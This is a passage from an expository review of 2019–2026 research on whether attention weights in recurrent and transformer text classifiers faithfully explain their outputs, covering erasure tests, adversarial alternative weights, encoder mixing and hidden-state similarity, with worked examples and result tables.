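Serrano and Smith asked whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer itself, a narrower question than Jain and Wallace's. Their datasets were larger and had five or ten classes. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The main models followed the hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues, with recurrent encoders that read in both directions. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, where each item is the hidden state for a sentence. Texts have between 4 and 16 of these items on average, depending on the dataset.

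Serrano and Smith erased an item at the attention layer by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one, then recomputed the output. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, erasing the first item leaves 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.75 and 0.25. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and that alone might change the output. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new outputs, and checked for a decision flip, a change in the class the model ranks first.

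They describe this as the lowest standard that attention might have to meet, because the test ignores how the encoder has already mixed information from different words and sentences. Attention could therefore pass and still mislead a reader about which words mattered. A failure is harder to excuse, because the encoder's mixing can't explain it.

Serrano and Smith compared the item with the largest weight to another item chosen at random from the same text. Erasing the top item changed the output more in the vast majority of cases. When the random item had the larger effect, the difference was usually close to zero and the two items usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny even when the top item's weight was higher by 0.4.

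The results for decision flips are similar. The last column of this table covers all cases where erasing the random item changed the decision, whether or not erasing the top item also did.

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Neither flips it | The random item flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 89.6% | 1.7% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 84.2% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 87.1% | 5.3% |
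| Yelp | 8.9% | 87.7% | 3.4% |

When only one of the two erasures changes the model's decision, it is usually the erasure of the top item. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither erasure changes the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because texts are repetitive. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. They still found the result surprising, since most of these texts have ten sentences or fewer.

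These unchanged decisions are only limited evidence against attention. If a reviewer complains about the food, the service and the price, there may be no single sentence whose removal would change the rating, and then no ranking could put such a sentence first. The cases do show that the model wouldn't necessarily have decided differently without the most attended sentence.

### Removing items until the decision flips

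To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith removed items from each text in order of weight, starting with the largest, until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, the decision should flip after few removals, because the items that support it should be at the top.

They compared attention with three other rankings of the items. The first was random, the second used the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the third used that gradient multiplied by the weight. Jain and Wallace's gradient is taken with respect to the input words instead. The ideal benchmark for the number of removals would have been the size of the smallest set of items that could flip the decision. A review of seven sentences has only 127 possible sets, but checking every set is infeasible for a text with hundreds of items.

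The two rankings differ for the invented three-word classifier from earlier. Its attention weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its class score was 0.711. Suppose it predicts the positive class whenever the score is above zero. Removing words in order of attention starts with the first word, which raises the score to about 1.92, so the decision flips only after the second word is also removed. The gradient ranking depends on the products w · h_j, which were 0.1, 3 and −1, so removing words in that order starts with the second word. The score falls to about −0.03, and the decision flips after one removal.

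Serrano and Smith trained 16 models, half with recurrent encoders and half with convolutional ones, and removed items until the model's decision changed. Removing the most attended items first often took fewer removals than removing items at random, but removing the items with the largest gradients first often took fewer still. In ten of the models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In each of those ten, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. Ranking items by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often worked slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

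This comparison favours the gradient. The gradient takes the output layer into account and is calculated for the class that the model predicted, whereas attention weights are the same whichever class a reader asks about. If a mixed review contains a sentence that strongly supports a lower rating than the model predicted, the model may rightly give it a lot of attention, but removing it strengthens the original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could also mean influence towards any class, in which case decision flips would be too strict a test. But the strict test is the relevant one for someone who wants to know why the model chose this class, and attention does worse on it than a simple alternative.

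A test in their appendix is more favourable to attention. When they removed only one item, removing the item ranked first by attention flipped the decision more often than removing the one ranked first by the gradient in 14 of the 24 models they trained, including the eight without an encoder. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mainly from texts in which removing any single item leaves the model's decision unchanged. This fits the results of Madsen and colleagues, in which attention also does best at the very top of the ranking.

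The disagreement also extends to items with more than negligible attention weights. Serrano and Smith added up the original attention weights of all the items that each ranking had removed by the time the decision flipped. For most models, the totals for the gradient ranking were often lower by around 0.25 or more. Removing items in gradient order therefore often flipped decisions while leaving in place items that together had a substantial share of the attention. This makes it harder to attribute Jain and Wallace's low correlations to noise among unimportant words.

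Serrano and Smith also tested "flat" models, which have a single attention layer over all the words of a text. Those with recurrent encoders often kept their original decision until a surprisingly large part of the text was erased. A softmax usually produces a few large weights and many tiny ones, so a heat map suggests that a handful of words determined the decision. Because erasing that handful was often not enough to change the decision, Serrano and Smith conclude that the words with large weights were not the reason for it.

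That doesn't quite follow. A recurrent encoder can store much the same information at many positions, and once the top ones are removed, rescaling shifts their weight to the rest. The model may well have used the top positions at first and fallen back on the others only after the removal. Serrano and Smith's better argument is that an explanation made up of hundreds of words would be of little use, even if every word were necessary.

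### Words and hidden states together

The two studies support each other because they find attention unreliable at different points. Jain and Wallace found at best a loose connection between attention weights and the importance of the input words. Serrano and Smith found that attention also ranks the hidden states unreliably, so the loose connection is probably not due only to the BiLSTM moving information between words. Serrano and Smith's results alone would leave open whether the words under the largest weights were the important ones, which Jain and Wallace tested more directly.

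Subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much of the trouble comes from the encoder, because the studies used different datasets, recurrent units and numbers of classes, and even their IMDB data differ. Applying both tests to the same models would have been more informative. Neither study covers translation, where Serrano and Smith expect decision flips to be too coarse a measure because almost any change might replace one word with another.

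Attention weights on hidden states can look much better by another standard. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compares the weights with how much information the hidden states contain about the output. For BiLSTMs with additive attention, a version of τ that gives more weight to highly attended positions averaged 0.92. But the paper first averages the largest weight in every text, then the second largest, and so on, and correlates these averages with the information at each rank. Across a whole dataset, then, hidden states with more attention tend to contain more information about the output. A heat map shows only one text, and the ranking could still be wrong in many individual texts.

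Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the findings. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) fairly cites both studies as reasons to intervene on a model instead of relying on its attention weights. Serrano and Smith erased hidden states and left the text unchanged, but the paper describes them as removing tokens and says that removing those with little attention sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". In the hierarchical recurrent models, erasing a random item changed the decision in at most about 5% of texts, and where it had a larger effect than erasing the most attended item, the difference was usually small. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

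Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments "convincing". They criticized the other half of the paper, in which Jain and Wallace replaced the model's attention weights with very different ones and often got nearly the same output.

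## If different weights give the same output, do the original weights explain it?

Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM gives a negative movie review containing the complaint "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its largest attention weight is on "waste". When they moved the attention to entirely different words, mainly "was", and changed nothing else in the model, the probability was still 0.01. The large original weight on "waste" therefore does not show that the word was the reason for the prediction.

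Their argument from cases like this has four steps:

1. If a model gave its output because of where its attention fell, attention that fell elsewhere should have led to a different output.
2. For many texts, very different weights lead to practically the same output.
3. Heat maps that highlight different words can't all be right about which word was responsible.
4. The alternative weights produce the output as well as the model's own weights do, so they have an equal claim to explain it.

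Jain and Wallace conclude that it is misleading to highlight the most attended words as the reason for an output. The only experimental finding in their argument is that different weights can give nearly the same output. They tested this on the models from their correlation study, first by shuffling the weights and then by searching for the most different weights that left the output nearly unchanged.

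### Shuffling the weights

The encoder computes the hidden states as usual. Jain and Wallace then randomly shuffle the attention weights among the positions, so that the weight on "waste" might move to "theater" or "kid", and recompute the output. They do this 100 times for each text and take the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original output. For the "waste" review, the median was 0.006.

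In many texts where one word had most of the attention, moving its weight to a random word changed the output only slightly. If that word were the reason for the output, the change should have been larger.

Nearly half of the shuffles could change the output drastically without affecting the median. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can also hide changes in the class score. The score of the "waste" review could have become far more negative, but its probability could not have fallen by more than 0.01.

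The clearest exception was the diabetes dataset. When the model had classified a discharge summary as belonging to a patient with diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops when the model doesn't attend to them enough. The summaries are so long that a shuffle will almost always move the weight off those words.

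Wiegreffe and Pinter note that outputs for the CNN questions, the most open-ended of the tasks, were also hard to change by shuffling the weights. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues again found little change when they shuffled the weights of LSTM models on several tasks, including question answering. By contrast, Moradi and colleagues' translation model kept few of its content words when its weights were randomly reordered.

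### Searching for the most different weights

A shuffle can only rearrange the weights that the model produced. In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace let the weights take any non-negative values that sum to 1, and searched for several alternatives at once that were as far as possible from the model's own weights and from each other:

maximize Σ_i JSD(α(i), α) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σ_(i<j) JSD(α(i), α(j))

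subject to TVD(y(i), y) ≤ ε for every i

α is the model's own weights and y is its output, α(1) to α(k) are the k alternatives, and y(i) is the output with the i-th alternative. They set ε, the largest change in output they would tolerate, to 0.01 for classification. For question answering they used 0.05, because small changes spread over many possible answers can add up to a fairly large distance. The search program improved the alternatives in small steps and penalized any that exceeded the limit. For each text, they recorded the greatest distance among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

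The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of weights is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose JSD from the originals was close to 0.69. Jain and Wallace expected distant alternatives to be harder to find when one word had a very large weight, but this was only weakly true. They published one example from each of eight of the datasets, and the output changed by 0.001 to 0.006 in these examples.

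Positive diabetes cases were again the exception, with alternatives much closer to the original weights. For negative cases, the search easily found distant ones.

A new heat map can be a large distance from the original and still suggest the same answer to a reader. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the published question-answering examples, the alternative weights fall on another occurrence of the right answer. In the bAbI example, the question is where Sandra is, and the story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden". Moving the weight from one "garden" to the other doesn't change the answer a reader would take from the map, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know which sentence the model used.

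### Why the alternatives exist

The invented three-word classifier computes the class score by multiplying each attention weight by its product w · h_j and adding the results, and different attention weights can give the same sum.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product w · h_j | 0.1 | 3 | −1 | |
| Model's own weights | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.711 |
| No weight on word 1 | 0 | 0.428 | 0.572 | 0.711 |
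| No weight on word 3 | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.711 |

The third row ignores the most attended word. The JSD between its weights and the model's own is about 0.34, half the maximum.

To find every alternative, let δ_j be the change in the weight of word j. The new weights must still sum to 1 and the score must stay the same, so

Σ_j δ_j = 0 and Σ_j δ_j (w · h_j) = 0

With three words, the changes to the weights that satisfy both equations are the multiples of (−4, 1.1, 2.9). The alternatives therefore lie on a straight line through the model's own weights. The line ends where a weight reaches zero, and the last two rows of the table show these two ends.

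For a text of T words, the weights that satisfy the same two equations generally form a set of T−2 dimensions, or 177 for an IMDB review of average length. Weights also can't be negative, which limits how far they can move but doesn't rule out alternatives. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any direction the equations allow keeps them all positive.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a stricter version of this result, which requires the entire weighted sum of vectors to stay the same, not just one score computed from it. If the vectors have d independent numbers, the weights for a text of T tokens must satisfy d+1 equations, so the set of alternatives has at least T−d−1 dimensions. Each attention head in BERT uses vectors of 64 numbers, so any text longer than 65 tokens has alternatives that nothing later in the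 network could distinguish from the original weights. The same algebra applies to a BiLSTM, but its hidden states are usually longer, so shorter texts may have no such alternatives.

The algebra guarantees that alternative weights exist, but not that they are very different from the original. In the three-word example, the first word's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.789, but the second word's weight can't fall below 0.211, because no other word has a large enough product to replace it. The positive diabetes cases may work the same way. If only a few words strongly support the diagnosis, any weights that preserve the output must give those words substantial weight. A negative diagnosis depends on the absence of such words, so attention to almost any part of the summary will preserve it.

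Jain and Wallace's limit also makes distant alternatives easier to find when the model is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a class score of about −4.6, and any score below about −3.9 keeps the probability between 0 and 0.02, within the limit. The search for the "waste" review therefore only had to keep the score below about −3.9. For a review with a probability of 0.5, it would have had to keep the score between −0.04 and 0.04.

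In the three-word example, the alternative weights also look less like rival explanations when we compare the products. With the model's own weights, the second word contributes 0.734 to a score of 0.711. With no weight on the first word, the second word contributes about 1.28, and the third word brings the score back down. The second word is the main support for the positive class in both cases. The heat maps seem to contradict each other because they show only the weights.

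Brunner and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by computing what all the equivalent weights share. They subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted sum and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention differed more from the ordinary weights as texts got longer, and in the middle layers it lacked their large values on the marker that separates two passages. However, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1.

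Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, claim to solve this with a similar calculation whose results always sum to 1 and are never negative. But the results can be negative. In the three-word example, if the model's weights were 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the calculation applied to the class score would give the third word −0.056. For the weights in the table, it gives 0.333, 0.336 and 0.331. All the equivalent weights share this result, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better explanation, because it shows the three words as about equally important when the second supplies nearly the whole score.

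### Who chooses the weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist, but dispute what Jain and Wallace infer from them. They argue that an attention distribution "is not a primitive", meaning that replacing it separately from the rest of the model damages the model. To put the largest weight on "was" in one review, the model's trained scoring function would have to score the hidden state at "was" above the one at "waste", and the same function would apply to every other review. Jain and Wallace avoided this constraint by choosing new weights for each text separately.

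In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues argue that nobody would have relied on the alternative weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that one explanation doesn't exclude another. Jain and Wallace had already accepted that several plausible explanations may exist for the same output, but they maintained that the model should then highlight all of them. A softmax can spread its weight over several words, but training doesn't require it to cover every word that would have been sufficient to produce the output.

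Jain replied to an early version of the criticism in a blog post, which he and Wiegreffe summarize in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than the heat map, but asked why they then publish heat maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that an output can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. The three-word example suggests that the weights alone often can't show this, since the largest weight is on a word that supplies less than a tenth of the score.

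### Can the model do without its weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on six of the two-class datasets. They first trained a BiLSTM that gives every hidden state an equal weight. On IMDB, its F1 score was 0.879, compared with 0.902 for ordinary attention. The difference was largest for diabetes (0.706 against 0.775) and smallest for the two news datasets and SST (0.822 against 0.831).

They excluded the news datasets from further tests because attention helped so little on them, but kept SST as a borderline case. This choice is hard to defend on the scores alone, because using equal weights lowered the score by 0.009 on SST and by 0.008 on the newsgroup posts they excluded.

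The test also doesn't show whether a particular newsgroup model relied on its attention, though it is a sensible way to choose datasets. A BiLSTM trained with equal weights can learn hidden states that work well with a plain average. One trained with ordinary attention may depend on unequal weights, even though another model could do the task without them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary without any deliberate attempt to change them. They trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters, and compared their attention weights with those of the original model. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For negative diabetes cases, they varied a great deal between seeds, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights far from the original ones there.

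This comparison is a useful control, but it can also count against heat maps. If a new random seed produces a different map for the same patient and diagnosis, readers can learn little from the map about which parts of the summary support that diagnosis, though each map might still be faithful to its own model. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge that high variation between seeds may be a reason not to use attention as a faithful explanation.

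### Giving the weights to another model

The third test checks whether the weights contain information useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted sum of the results. They fixed the weights for each text in advance, during both training and testing. If the BiLSTM gives more weight to informative words, its weights should help this classifier more than equal weights do.

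The table gives the F1 scores, with the BiLSTM's in the first two rows. The adversary in the last row is a model trained to have different attention weights from the original.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
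| Word-by-word, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even did better than a BiLSTM with equal weights. This is strong evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. They identify words that are informative on their own, at least on average over a dataset.

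The adversary's weights were much less helpful. On IMDB they gave 0.700, compared with 0.863 for equal weights, so they must have shifted weight away from informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not a real alternative to the originals.

Anemia is an exception, where the adversary's weights score 0.932 and the original ones 0.931. The researchers attribute this partly to the dataset's many positive cases, which tend to contain a few indicative words. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original ones on this dataset than on the others.

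The test measures how useful the weights are to a model without context, not how faithfully they describe a model with context. The adversary's encoder could store a summary of the review in the hidden state at "the", and the model could attend to that position. Its weights would then accurately show which hidden state it used, but they would be useless to a classifier that sees only the word "the". The results make the original heat maps more credible as guides to informative words. But the results can't confirm that the highlighted words were the reason for a particular output, because hidden states can carry information from other words.

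### Training a model to attend elsewhere

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the original model's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, training minimizes

TVD(y_a, y_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. The first term is the difference between their outputs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and the minus sign rewards a larger distance. With λ = 0, the adversary only imitates the outputs. As λ increases, training tolerates larger errors in the outputs in exchange for more distant attention. A single set of parameters has to work for all texts, including test texts that the adversary never saw in training.

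The results for IMDB and diabetes show how much this exchange costs. TVD and JSD are averages over the test texts.

| Dataset | λ | F1 | TVD of outputs | JSD of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
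| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |

On IMDB, the adversary with λ = 0.001 was as accurate as the original model, although its attention was very different. Its outputs differed from the original model's by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 when training did not reward different attention. Even with almost no overlap in attention, the F1 score was 0.888, higher than that of the BiLSTM with equal weights. The adversaries for anemia and SST also reached a JSD of about 0.5 with little or no loss of accuracy.

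The Diabetes model was harder to manipulate, and its F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. The average TVD of 0.051 can understate large changes for patients with diabetes, because they make up only about a fifth of the test set. When Wiegreffe and Pinter separated the two classes, they found that outputs for the positive cases changed as soon as attention began to move. Jain and Wallace, using a different method, also found that Diabetes was an exception.

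Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerates how easy attention is to manipulate. When the new weights were equally far from the originals, choosing them separately for each text changed the outputs much less than training a whole model to produce them. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on a single word, while a trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. Their summary for AIhub says that alternative weights exist but are "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed".

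The correction to the size of the effect is fair, but the table supports the skeptics more than this wording suggests. On IMDB, a whole model learned to attend to mostly different words with almost no loss in performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede the main point, that such models can exist for some classification tasks, and write that this "should provide pause" to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention. Pruthi and colleagues also trained models whose attention misled people about what the models used.

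The concession may not extend to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* applied the same training method to question answering and sentence pairs but did not produce weights far from the originals. Attention weights may be harder to change in those tasks because they depend on a question or a second sentence. But the fact that one training method failed doesn't prove that no model has distant weights and the same output.

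### What remains of the argument

Jain and Wallace search for alternative weights while keeping the model's hidden states fixed, so their results concern that model and that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary produces its weights in the normal way, but its hidden states also differ from the original model's. Their result shows that the task doesn't require a model to attend to particular words, but it doesn't show what the original model did.

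Jacovi and Goldberg treat such an adversary as a counterexample to the faithfulness of attention because it gives the same outputs as the original model with different heat maps. The counterexample works only if models with the same outputs reason in the same way, which is doubtful.

Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights often give nearly the same output is the best supported of the four steps in their argument. Their critics reproduced it with a stricter method, and the algebra shows why it should be common in long texts. However, positive diabetes cases are an exception, and the evidence is weaker outside classification.

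The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the alternative weights explain the output as well as the original ones do. The model computed the original weights and used them to produce the output, and it never computed the alternatives. The original weights also helped the word-by-word model far more than the adversary's did on three of the four datasets. The heat map with the weight on "was" describes a calculation that an experimenter set up, so it can't show that the heat map with the weight on "waste" is wrong about the calculation the model performed.

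Different attention should have led to a different output only if the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste" and not to other words. Moving the attention didn't change the output, which counts against that explanation, but a heat map alone can't support such a strong claim in the first place.

Jain and Wallace suggest using the greatest distance their search finds to measure how reliable a heat map is for a given text. A small distance would mean that the output requires attention close to the model's own. A large distance is harder to interpret, because a long text and a confident model can produce it even when the most attended word contributes most to the score. In a classifier with a linear output layer, it would be more direct to calculate each position's contribution to the score.

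## Why do the results vary with the encoder and the task?

Moving the attention to other words changed the output very little for many movie reviews, but a great deal for patients with diabetes and for most content words in Moradi and colleagues' translations. Much of this variation depends on how much the encoder mixes information between positions, and some depends on whether the model classifies a single text or relates one text to another.

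### One word stored under another

Suppose a classifier processes the two-word review "awful film" from left to right. Its linear output layer computes a score for the negative class. The vector for "awful" (e_1) would contribute 4 to this score if it had all the weight, and the vector for "film" (e_2) would contribute 1. The first hidden state can only contain "awful", but the second has kept mostly the earlier word:

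h_1 = e_1

h_2 = 0.9 e_1 + 0.1 e_2

Suppose also that nearly all the attention falls on position 2. The class score is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and a heat map would shade only "film". An experimenter can delete a word by replacing its vector with zeros, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, or erase position 2 at the attention layer. The table shows what happens in each case.

| Intervention | Score for the negative class | Change |
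|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | |
| Delete "awful" from the input | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Delete "film" from the input | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Erase position 2 at the attention layer | 4.0 | +0.3 |

Deleting "awful", which receives no attention, removes nearly the whole score, while deleting "film", which receives all of it, has little effect. The weights correctly show that the model used the hidden state at position 2. The heat map is misleading because it labels that state "film", although the state mostly contains information about "awful".

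Erasing position 2 doesn't change the decision either, because all the weight moves to position 1, which also contains "awful". Mixing can therefore produce both results that counted against attention in 2019: a poor match between attention weights and the importance of input words, and decisions that stay the same when the most attended positions are removed.

Jain and Wallace hypothesized that attention weights can be poor explanations because they are computed on hidden states that every word can influence, but displayed over the original words. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, drew a parallel with Koehn and Knowles' shifted translation matrix and suggested that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words across many positions.

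In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) tested for this spreading directly. They took a trained BiLSTM classifier, put all the attention on one position at a time, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. If each hidden state mainly represented its own word, neutral words would give a probability near 0.5. In the movie-review sentence they plotted, most words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The average across the AG News articles was 0.89, so a typical hidden state was enough to tell world news from business news, regardless of which word it represented. The average was only 0.57 for the anemia summaries, which are about 1,900 words long. The signal doesn't seem to reach every position in a text of that length.

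### Encoders that mix less

If mixing is responsible, attention should do better with an encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace trained such models. In their "average" encoder, each hidden state is the word's embedding after one ordinary network layer, with no information from other words. The table shows Kendall's τ between attention and gradient importance for this encoder and the BiLSTM. Rows with several values have one for each class or, for bAbI, one for each task.

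| Dataset | BiLSTM | Average encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

Part of this gap between encoders arises because the gradient was calculated with the attention weights held fixed. But leave-one-out importance, which lets the weights change, shows a similar gap. Its correlation with attention averaged about 0.375 higher for the simple encoder.

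The algebra shows why. Without mixing, no other hidden state contains word t, so deleting the word is the same as erasing its hidden state. If the word's weight is α_t, the context vector c changes by

α_t (c − h_t) / (1 − α_t)

A larger weight therefore means a larger change, unless h_t is close to c. Weights still don't match effects on the output exactly, because the effects also depend on the length and direction of c − h_t, as in the three-word example.

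The comparison also makes it harder to blame the BiLSTM's low correlations on noise among unimportant words. The simple encoder's texts are just as long and have just as many such words, yet its correlations are much higher. (Its attention may be less noisy for some other reason, but the number of words alone can't explain the gap.)

The simple encoder classifies about as well as the BiLSTM, but it is much worse at answering questions. The τ of 0.84 on the second bAbI task therefore comes from a model that is far less able to do the task than the BiLSTM.

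Serrano and Smith removed hidden states in order of attention until the model's decision flipped, and compared models with different encoders. Some had a recurrent encoder that covers the whole text, some had a convolutional encoder in which each hidden state depends on at most two neighbours on either side, and some had no encoder. In the flat models, which have one attention layer over all the words, decisions flipped after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder.

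Recurrent and convolutional encoders differed much less in the hierarchical models. The final attention layer in these models covers sentences, and a typical text has so few sentences that two neighbours on either side make up a large part of it. At this level, a convolutional encoder therefore mixes information across the text nearly as much as a recurrent one.

Removing hidden states in random order also flipped the decisions of most encoder-free models sooner, which Serrano and Smith took as a sign that these models' decisions were more brittle in general. Earlier flips therefore don't by themselves show that attention ranks the hidden states better. Comparing attention with the gradient ranking is more informative, because brittleness should make flips come sooner under both. With an encoder, the gradient ranking often needed far fewer removals than attention did. Without one, attention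 did about as well as the gradient or better, although the product of the two was still often more efficient.

The models with less mixing were also less accurate. On Yelp reviews, the flat models scored 62.3% with the recurrent encoder, 60.7% with the convolutional one and 58.2% with none. On Amazon reviews the figures were 56.6%, 54.4% and 50.2%.

Adding recurrent layers should increase mixing, because each layer combines states that the layer below has already mixed. Tutek and Šnajder tested models with up to three LSTM layers, replacing the trained attention weights with equal weights without retraining. The table shows how many F1 points (out of 100) the models lost.

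| Dataset | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| AG News | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Tutek and Šnajder call these results "far from conclusive" because they reused settings chosen for one layer. Still, the loss in performance from using equal weights shrinks with every added layer on all four datasets. With three layers, the newsgroup model classified exactly as well with equal weights as with its own, so a heat map of its attention weights would not explain why it chose baseball over hockey.

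### When the hidden states are alike

In the extreme case, every position has the same hidden state h. The context vector is then

c = Σ_j α_j h = h Σ_j α_j = h

because the weights sum to 1. Every possible set of weights gives the same context vector and the same output.

Hidden states in a real model are never identical, but the argument extends to similar ones. Write each hidden state as h_j = m + d_j, where m is the average hidden state and d_j is what sets position j apart. Replacing the weights α_j with other weights β_j changes the context vector by

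Σ_j (β_j − α_j) d_j

The shared part m cancels out because both sets of weights sum to 1. Suppose m contributes 3 to the class score and no d_j can contribute more than 1 in either direction. The score then lies between 2 and 4 whatever the weights are, so no change to the attention can flip the decision.

Mohankumar and colleagues, in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states of trained LSTMs are. Their LSTMs process the text in one direction only. The measure, called conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

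conicity = (1/n) Σ_j cos(h_j, m)

A conicity of 1 means that all n hidden states point the same way. Unrelated directions still give a value above 0. If the states have equal lengths and are at right angles, the conicity is 1/√n, or 0.24 for 17 words and 0.02 for 1,900. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also calculated conicity for random directions. Across their 14 datasets and subtasks, the LSTMs' conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, far above the random values.

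They then added conicity to the training loss so that the LSTM would learn less similar hidden states, and called the result a Diversity LSTM. The table compares it with an ordinary LSTM and with a word-by-word model, whose hidden states contain no context. QQP is a set of question pairs from Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Conicity: random | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Accuracy: LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Word by word |
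|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79% | 79.95% | 80.05% |
| IMDB | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49% | 88.54% | 88.29% |
| Amazon | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.73% | 92.90% | 87.88% |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.31% | 91.99% | 85.39% |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.23% | 76.96% | 75.35% |
| QQP | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 78.74% | 78.40% | 77.78% |
| bAbI, first task | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.10% | 100.00% | 42.00% |
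| CNN questions | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.07% | 58.19% | 37.40% |

Most of the losses in accuracy are small, but the model lost nearly five points on the CNN questions. On SST it did no better than the word-by-word model, so it may have reduced the similarity there by no longer using context. It remained far more accurate than the word-by-word model on the Amazon reviews and the bAbI questions, so that explanation doesn't apply to them.

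Mohankumar and colleagues also built an Orthogonal LSTM, which subtracts from each new hidden state whatever it shares with the average of the earlier ones. Its accuracy varied more between tasks, rising from 40.1% to 56.1% on the second bAbI task and falling from 63.1% to 54.3% on the CNN questions.

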